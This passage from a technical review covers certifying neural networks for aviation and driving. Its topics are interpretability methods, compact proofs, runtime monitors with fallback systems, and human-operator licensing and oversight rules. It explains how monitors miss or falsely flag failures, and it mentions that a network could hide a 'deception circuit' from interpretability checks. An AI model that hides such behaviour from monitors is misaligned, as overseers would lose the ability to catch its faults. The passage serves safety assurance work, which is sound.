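3. The tree takes control and reaches situations that the network would have avoided. The program records these too, together with the action the network would have chosen.
4. The program trains a new tree on all the data, with more weight on situations where a wrong action is costly.
5. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

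Researchers proved that a decision tree derived from a neural network never loses a toy version of the video game Pong. They also proved that another tree keeps the system stable in the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they came from. The tree replaces the network, so a reviewer reads the model that will run. However, these tasks have a few measured inputs, such as the ball's position and speed, so the results do not extend to raw camera images.

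### Named concepts and leaking information

In a concept bottleneck model for images, a neural network scores concepts that people have named, and a simple model makes the decision from those scores alone. A runway detector might score "centre line", "threshold markings" and "parallel edges", and report a runway if at least two are present. A reviewer can read the final rule, and the developer can measure how often the network gets each concept wrong.

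In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues compared the accuracy of bottleneck models with that of ordinary networks. Bottleneck models graded arthritis in knee X-rays at least as accurately as an ordinary network. In recognising bird species, an ordinary network misclassified about 17.5 per cent of images, while a bottleneck model misclassified about 24 per cent if its two parts were trained separately and about 20 per cent if they were trained together. The loss of accuracy thus varies even between image tasks, and probably depends on whether the chosen concepts contain the information needed for the decision.

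The scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest. Suppose the network typically gives "centre line" a score of 0.93 at one airport and 0.88 at another. The final model can learn to tell the airports apart from this difference, although both scores indicate a centre line. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" to decide whether handwritten digits other than 4 and 5 were odd or even. The results were clearly better than chance, although the two scores should have been useless for this task.

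A developer can reduce leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1, though this usually makes the model less accurate. The network that produces the scores remains a black box. If the wet-road input to the three-rule controller came from a camera, reviewers could establish what the car does on a road classified as wet, but they would need statistical tests to determine how often that classification is right.

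### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability begins with the numbers inside a network, called activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, patterns across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns a dictionary of such patterns. It represents each set of activations x as a sum of patterns dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and training minimises:

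|x − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second favours using few patterns. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains "runway" (1, 0), "cloud" (0, 1) and "aircraft" (0.6, 0.8). Runway at strength 3 plus cloud at strength 4 reconstructs the activations exactly, and so does aircraft at strength 5. Aircraft alone has the lower penalty, so training favours it. With a different dictionary, the same activations would have a different meaning.

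Finding information inside a network does not establish that the network uses it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. Researchers can test whether the information matters with a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and observe the output. At a closing speed of 30 and a gap of 1,000 metres, the braking network from the earlier sections has a score of 14 and brakes. Setting the first neuron to 0 changes nothing, but setting the second to 0 lowers the score to −6 and the car drives on. The second neuron therefore causes the false stop, because its formula, max(0, *v* − 20), ignores the gap.

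A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that produces a particular behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, researchers fix all activations outside it, for example at zero or at their averages, and check, usually on sampled inputs, whether the output stays nearly the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that circuits tested on samples are fragile. They joined a network and its candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small range around the chosen images.

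For TaxiNet, which uses images from a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling passed this check. Circuits built with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger, averaging 6.8 image filters compared with 5.8. Finding a circuit took three minutes with the verifier and a hundredth of a second by sampling. For small colour photographs, 46.5 per cent of the sampled circuits passed, and finding a circuit with the verifier took almost 50 minutes.

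A circuit proven to reproduce a network's behavior may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network of six parts that returns its second input, in which one part produces this result alone and two others produce it together. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness by guaranteeing that its circuits stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find them.

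### How much researchers can explain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, contains some of the most detailed results for a large language model. The team replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute and traced how features combined to produce an answer. For example, when the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they could follow its steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's about half the time.

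Anthropic researchers followed this in 2026 with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later and helps researchers follow multi-step reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that the lens is most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that, because it works with individual word fragments, it can confuse a long technical term with another word that begins the same way.

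Features can help an auditor who has a narrow question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a test with two small language models, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. The three most important features contained nearly all the information in the full explanation that an auditor could use to tell the models apart. But this auditor knew what to look for, unlike an assessor who asks whether a model has any dangerous behaviour.

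Other results are discouraging. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had lost much of the information the model uses. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and made work on them a lower priority. Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues report that these models often reconstruct the original input and guess a plausible explanation from it.

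### Compact proofs for a small transformer

A formal proof is a stricter test of whether researchers understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention layer, which weighs the inputs against each other, and they averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

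They first worked out how the models find the largest number. Attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in value, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. The number 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47 but only about 3.4 times as much as 49, so close numbers are harder to separate.

The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs it on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, sequences. The next proof uses the model's structure:

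1. It separates the calculation into the attention weights, the copying step and a direct path that bypasses attention.
2. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could prove that certain simpler sequences settle the harder ones. For 50, 12, 7 and 30, with 30 in last place, it is enough to check sequences that combine 50 and 30 with only 12s or only 7s.
3. A program checks these simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, and reuses intermediate results.
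4. It counts a sequence as correct only if all its simpler versions pass. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which may be lower than the true figure.

The program's running time determines the length of the proof. An even shorter proof, called sub-cubic, uses the whole explanation. It does not require checking any three numbers together, and it uses worst-case bounds for whatever it leaves out.

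| Proof | Knowledge used | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate paths and weighted averaging | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the model therefore shortened the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The loss looks larger to a certifier, because the cubic proof allows an error rate of 4.7 per cent, almost 60 times the true rate. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the model gave better bounds.

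The main obstacle to such proofs for larger models is that small errors accumulate. Each simplification introduces an error, and a proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst way. A hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, although with random signs they would typically add up to about 0.1. Simplifying the attention calculation as a whole caused little error. When the researchers simplified each of its component matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. Their models also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a normal transformer.

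### Successors to the compact proofs

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of ordinary neurons in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, which means that the count returns to 0 after 58. They found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve and that the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral. This let them bound the layer's error without running every input, though they aimed only to prove that the error was smaller than the quantity being calculated.

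Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Neither account yielded a useful bound on accuracy. A more complete account gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend such proofs as a general way to grade explanations.

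The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, but it doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that the unexplained parts of a network behave randomly until someone finds a pattern in them. Its estimates of the small transformers' accuracy were much closer to the true value than the proven bounds were.

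ARC scores an explanation by adding the information it contains to the surprise that remains after it is given. In its example, a logic circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, which is 256 bits of surprise without an explanation. Noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the total to about 107 bits. Explaining that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

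Such an estimate can change when someone discovers a new pattern, so a certifier could not treat it as a guarantee. The method is also far from practical use. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that the method beats random sampling for wide networks, but only before training, when their weights are still random.

### What an assessor could accept

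An assessor could already accept a review of a readable model as design evidence if the model's inputs are measured quantities and the model is short enough to check in full. Each rule can serve as a low-level requirement, which removes the obstacle that limited Dmitriev and colleagues' argument to Level D. The developer would still have to justify the thresholds with data and test the sensors that supply the inputs.

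Findings about a network's internals are better used as supporting evidence. If they reveal a fault, engineers can confirm it by running the network, as with the neuron that ignores the gap. A search that finds no fault is weak evidence that none exists. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often study a readable approximation of the network, so the original may contain a "deception circuit" even if the approximation does not.

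Nobody has settled how complete an explanation must be. Barez and colleagues propose to judge explanations by five criteria, including completeness, but concede that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. A high percentage of explained behaviour could also mislead. For example, an explanation of the braking network that uses only its first neuron is exact at every closing speed up to 20 metres per second. If only 1 per cent of recorded situations are faster, this explanation accounts for at least 99 per cent of the recorded behaviour, yet it omits the neuron that causes every false stop at long range. A standard would therefore have to specify the percentage, the inputs it covers and how severe the unexplained failures may be.

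## Runtime monitors and conventional fallback systems

Reviews, proofs and tests done before a network enters service will miss some of its failures. Engineers can limit the harm by adding two conventional components, a runtime monitor that checks the system during operation and a simpler fallback system that takes over when a check fails. This approach is called runtime assurance.

In May 2016 an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system, saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and points out that the monitor's design does not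 depend on how the guarded controller works. The same design can therefore guard a person or a neural network.

### One cycle of the architecture

Suppose a neural network drives a car from camera images, and the monitor has its own radar and speed sensor. The system repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. The network proposes a command, such as accelerating at 3 m/s².
2. The monitor reads the gap ahead and the speed from its own sensors. It calculates whether the car could still stop in time if it carried out this command until the next check.
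3. If so, a switch passes the command to the engine and brakes. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command, which is full braking.

Engineers call a design with this kind of switch the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the proposed command only as much as safety requires, for example by reducing acceleration from 3 m/s² to 1 m/s². A filter interferes less with the network than a switch does, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle.

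The designer also decides when the network regains control. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a stated condition holds, such as the car standing still. An unlatched switch returns control to the network as soon as the car is back in a safe state, so near the limit the car may alternate between braking and accelerating. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a switch that never returns control to the network. Its fallback ideally brings the aircraft to a safe stop, so a single false alarm ends the flight.

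### The recovery condition

The monitor must act while the fallback can still reach a safe state. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the condition is:

gap ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the sensor reading and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 9 + 56.25 = 65.25 metres to stop.

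This figure assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the network is accelerating the car at 3 m/s², the speed reaches 30.9 m/s before the brakes act, and the car needs 68.8 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until the gap was 65.25 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s. The monitor must therefore allow for the worst command the network could give during the delay.

On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the required gap grows to 128.5 metres. A radar with a range of 100 metres would detect the obstacle too late, so the designer would have to limit the speed in the wet. The monitor also needs reliable information about the road surface, or it must always apply the wet-road limits.

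For complicated vehicles, the recovery condition may have no short formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback's manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends in a state known to be safe. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The safe state depends on the vehicle. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might circle in clear airspace.

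### Assurance of the monitor

With this architecture, the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires the monitor to have a higher assurance level than the function it checks and to receive trusted inputs. A failure of the learned function must not cause the monitor to fail, for example by overwriting shared memory. If engineers build the monitor into the same component as the network, they have to raise the network to the monitor's assurance level or accept a monitor with no more assurance than the network.

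The standards body ASTM has standardized the architecture as F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions, including commercial products not developed to aerospace standards. The added components must meet design assurance requirements, and the standard covers how to set the safe boundaries.

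Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of the standard's complex functions, although the standard does not single out neural networks. The architecture is meant to keep any unexpected behavior by the component from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the guarded controller. If it often failed, the vehicle would spend much of its time under fallback control.

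### What a monitor can check

Physical limits such as the stopping-distance check suit controllers, because sensors can measure speed and distance directly. They are less useful for a network that recognises runways, because no simple limit separates a correct detection from a wrong one. They can still reject impossible outputs, such as a runway position that jumps 200 metres from one image to the next.

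A cross-check compares independent sources. If the camera system estimates that the vehicle ahead is 80 metres away and the radar estimates 60, at least one is wrong. The monitor may not be able to identify which, but it can use the shorter distance.

Other monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple one for runway images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four falls outside its usual range in the training data. The monitor doesn't use any information from the network, so it also rejects unusual images that the network would handle correctly.

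A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. They warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so they added a geometric check adapted from satellite navigation:

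1. The system calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. It calculates where the corners of the known runway should appear from there.
3. It adds up the squared differences between these and the network's corners, measured in predicted standard deviations.
4. If the total is too large, it rejects the result.

The corners have eight coordinates, and determining position and orientation takes six, which leaves two for the check. If the uncertainty estimates are correct, the total exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so a limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent. Without that correction, the totals would be 1.44 times too large and false alarms would rise to about 8 in 1,000.

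The check clearly separated normal results from simulated faults in which the network misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. This result is promising, but it covers only one kind of fault, which distorts the runway's shape. If all four corners shift together, the picture looks like a correct view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors make a fault undetectable.

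### Measured detection and false alarms

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second was the detector of unfamiliar inputs. The third compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

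| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31 per cent of all images. They rejected 41 per cent of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The results that passed all three checks were therefore only slightly more reliable than the full set of results.

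This comparison is somewhat unfair to the monitor of operating conditions, because that monitor is meant to keep the detector within its approved conditions and the test set included images from outside them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification. They still conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

A second test used images with added blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image and so caught every error, while the monitor of values inside the network caught only 6 per cent of the errors, probably because the noise distorted those values too. With one type of blur at medium strength, the detector was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught only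 about one error in six.

### The safety net for collision avoidance

A monitor can do much better if the right answer is already known for every input, as it is for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose networks replace large tables of scores. Before the system enters service, a safety net compares the network's advice with the table's at every grid point and stores the correct advice wherever they disagree. In flight, the system checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

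The braking network from the earlier sections can serve as a small example, with the rule "brake if the gap is less than three times the closing speed" as its reference. The grid has twelve points:

| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap 25 m | Gap 50 m | Gap 75 m | Gap 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Only the rule brakes | Neither brakes | Neither brakes | Neither brakes |
| 20 | Both brake | Both brake | Neither brakes | Neither brakes |
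| 30 | Both brake | Both brake | Both brake | Only the network brakes |

The safety net stores two exceptions, "brake" for a speed of 10 and a gap of 25, and "do not brake" for a speed of 30 and a gap of 100. The combined system then matches the rule at all twelve points.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified horizontal and vertical versions of ACAS X. They trained and tested each network on its complete lookup table because they wanted it to reproduce known answers, not generalise to new inputs.

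| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both combined systems agree with the tables at every grid point and would fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. On a workstation, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs about one per second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the comparison satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation, because it covers every grid point.

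The guarantee does not cover inputs between grid points, which the system rounds to the nearest grid point. In the braking example, a speed of 24 and a gap of 65 round to 20 and 75, so the car does not brake, although the rule requires braking at any gap below 72. In HCAS, neighbouring grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and up to 8,000 feet apart in range. The original system interpolates between grid points instead of rounding. An earlier safety net, from 2021, used formal verifiers to cover continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach. Any mistake in the table also remains in the combined system.

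The memory saving is unclear. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 gigabytes that ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems, and their safety nets return only the advice, not the scores. A plain list of that advice in grid order, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues propose a more compact format for the exceptions, which would reduce the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB.

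The method would be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, which has an estimated 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system. A plain list for just one part would exceed the available memory. But if the full system also had 40 parts with 99.65 per cent agreement, the exceptions would take more than 2 gigabytes even at 13 bytes each. The networks would have to agree with the table more often, or each exception would have to be stored in fewer bytes.

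### Shared causes of failure

Without a complete table, a monitor will miss some failures. If a model fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures, the rate of undetected failures is:

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This meets the numerical target for a major failure (level C). The 1 per cent must refer to the situations in which the model actually fails, and these may be the hardest ones for the monitor too. Suppose that half of the model's failures occur in fog and that the monitor, which uses the same camera, misses all of those. It then misses slightly more than half of all failures, and the rate is about:

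10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is 50 times higher and meets only the target for a minor failure (level D). Even if fog caused 5 per cent of the model's failures, the monitor would miss about 6 per cent in total, and the rate would be six times the original estimate. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but they can still share a power supply or sit behind the same dirty windscreen.

The monitor's miss rate also determines how reliable the network has to be. In their illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues allow one undetected runway in 10,000 approaches. The network could meet that limit while failing once in 100 approaches if the monitor missed 1 per cent of failures, but only once in 5,000 if the monitor missed half.

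The miss rate is difficult to measure in service. To claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs to see the monitor catch about 300 independent failures without a miss. At 10⁻³ failures per hour, this would take 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole system directly against the level C target. Developers can save time by causing failures deliberately, as Valentin and colleagues did, but the artificial failures must then resemble real ones.

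The fallback can fail too. If it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the total in the first example rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

### False alarms

Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, a monitor that makes ten checks a second will give 36 false alarms in 1,000 hours. A model with a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour will fail about once in that time, so 97 per cent of the alarms will be false.

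False alarms can be dangerous. If one unnecessary full braking in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, these false alarms cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. That is more than three times the rate of undetected failures in the first example, so a more sensitive monitor could make the car less safe overall.

Requiring several suspicious readings in a row reduces false alarms, at least when whatever causes the false alarms is brief. But waiting for two more readings takes 0.2 seconds, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. The designer must add this distance to the recovery condition, so the monitor has to start reacting earlier, when the evidence of danger is weaker.

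### Functions without a safe fallback

Runtime assurance requires a safe state that the system can reach without the learned function. A landing aircraft that loses its runway detection can usually climb away and try again, but this becomes harder close to the ground or with little fuel. Switching off a collision-avoidance system is unsafe when another aircraft is 15 seconds away. The safety net avoids this problem because it replaces wrong advice with correct advice.

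Providing a fallback for perception is particularly difficult because, as Dario and colleagues note, complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. A second network would need its own evidence and might fail on the same images. The fallback therefore has to be an action that does not depend on the missing information, such as braking or climbing. If no such action is available in some conditions, the developer can exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

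Many designs instead hand control to a person, but the monitor must still raise the alarm early enough for that person to recover. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before braking starts and more than 50 metres while stopping, so the alarm would have to come more than 200 metres from the obstacle.

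## Certifying the human operator

When a monitor raises an alarm, many designs rely on a pilot, driver or doctor to correct the problem, so the system's safety also depends on that person. Certifying people is much older than certifying machines. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the guilds of the 12th century, whose members could cite membership as proof of skill. Modern licences serve the same purpose for people who operate machines, but most licensing tests are designed for operators who make the decisions.

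### What a licence tests

An applicant for a private pilot's licence in the United States must have a medical certificate and at least 40 hours of flying, and must pass a written test and a flight test with an examiner. The holder may not fly for pay and needs a further qualification to fly in cloud. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Doctors likewise take examinations and practise under supervision before they may work alone. Lohn finds that operator licences generally require tests, experience and continued checks of fitness for duty.

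The practical tests can be short. A British driving test includes about 40 minutes on the road, and one serious fault is enough to fail. Statistically, 40 minutes without a serious fault supports only the claim that the driver commits at most one every 13 minutes. Examiners accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. By the age of 17, an applicant has spent years learning to recognise objects in rain and at dusk, knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, and wants to stay alive. The test covers only what driving lessons have added, and the record of millions of earlier drivers shows that this is usually enough. In the United States there is roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven.

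Regulators also assume that the people they license will use good judgement in emergencies that no examiner can list in advance. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* points out that European rules authorise pilots to deviate from them in an emergency, and that US rules give the pilot in command similar authority.

Finally, licensing an operator assumes that the machine itself is sound. Blasch and colleagues describe how an examiner assesses a driver in a car whose hardware and software are already certified. A driver who passes in one approved car may drive most others, because their pedals and steering work in much the same way. Large airliners differ more, so pilots need a separate qualification for each type. Operators of learned systems may also need a separate qualification for each system, since two driving assistants with identical controls can fail in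 quite different conditions. Blasch and colleagues would first certify the hardware and software for a particular kind of data and application, and then license the person who uses them.

### New tasks for the operator

Fisher and colleagues define levels of autonomy by what the operator still has to do. Under partial autonomy, the machine has control, but the operator must keep watching and be ready to intervene immediately. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond when the machine signals for help. An ordinary driving test does not examine whether a person can supervise a machine or respond to its signals in these ways.

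Blasch and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could switch off its AI when fog makes the images too noisy, and return control to the driver. The driver would then take over when visibility is worst, perhaps after reading for half an hour. The licensing test for such a car would have to check whether the driver knows that the AI may switch off in fog, notices the handover, and can work out within seconds where the other vehicles are.

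Operators benefit from experiencing an automated aid's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although not completely. A lecture on the aid's limits might not have had the same effect.

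Operators also need to keep the skills for tasks that the machine normally does for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots need the latter two skills to notice that an automated system is wrong. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), two pilots' associations ask for training that preserves core skills and for trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

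### EASA's levels of automation

EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is split between the system and its user. Level 0, which EASA describes in a conference paper of September 2026, covers systems that gather and analyse information without any link to a decision. The other levels are as follows:

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation needed in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
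| 1A | The user, with better information | Display of nearby traffic | No more than for existing displays |
| 1B | The user, with advice | Choice of an airport for a diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | The system, in tasks assigned in advance; the user can override it | Automatic configuration for landing | Feedback on what the system decides and does |
| 2B | User and system, who can reassign tasks as they work; the user can override | Virtual co-pilot | Enough for the two to work out a joint solution |
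| 3A | The system; a remote person can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

At Level 2B, for example, a virtual co-pilot might be responsible for speed during a descent while the pilot is responsible for the aircraft's attitude. Only one of them may have a given task at any moment, so the pilot does not touch the throttles.

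The levels describe authority, and the assurance level separately reflects how severe a failure would be. A Level 1B assistant that recommends a closed airport to a crew short of fuel could contribute to a disaster even though the pilot makes the decision.

EASA considers the user's accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 but expects Level 3 to require new rules. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's proposed Issue 03, a person could oversee a Level 3 system remotely and intervene only after an alert, or an independent technical system could oversee it instead. The second option replaces the operator with a runtime monitor, which would need the evidence required for such monitors rather than a licence.

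### Operational explainability

EASA's objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover what the user learns during operation. The developer first decides which outputs need an explanation, then makes each explanation clear and relevant enough for the user to judge whether the decision is appropriate.

For an assistant that recommends a diversion airport, the explanation could include:

- the goal, such as landing as soon as possible or saving fuel
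- the circumstances the system considered, such as runway length and wind
- the sources, such as the time and origin of the weather report
- the weight it gave to each factor, and any trade-off between cost and risk
- the assumptions and conditions behind its training

A pilot can't read a full explanation of a system's output in an emergency. EASA asks developers to adapt the amount of detail to the task, the urgency and the user's expertise, and to let users ask for more. If users can adjust it, the setting has to be part of the design.

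The right time for an explanation also varies. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, the explanation may come afterwards. EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explanation, since it helps them interpret the system's behaviour without reading anything.

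Two further objectives cover failures. EXP-18 requires that users have procedures for responding to alerts that the system has left its operational design domain or has low confidence. EXP-19 requires that users receive warnings of unsafe conditions early enough to act.

EASA suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation. This could work against the guidance's purpose, because a user who trusts the system too much most needs information that might reveal an error. Objective EXP-17 requires valid explanations, but Issue 02 lists no means of demonstrating validity, so a pilot may receive a clear and timely explanation that is not faithful to the model.

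### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

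Article 14 does not apply directly to certified aircraft, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in aviation rules. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response. The Act does not specify how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch. A company could provide a stop button, a manual and a training course without knowing whether its staff would notice a wrong output. In its conference paper, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

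### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong instructions, its users followed them about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted them.

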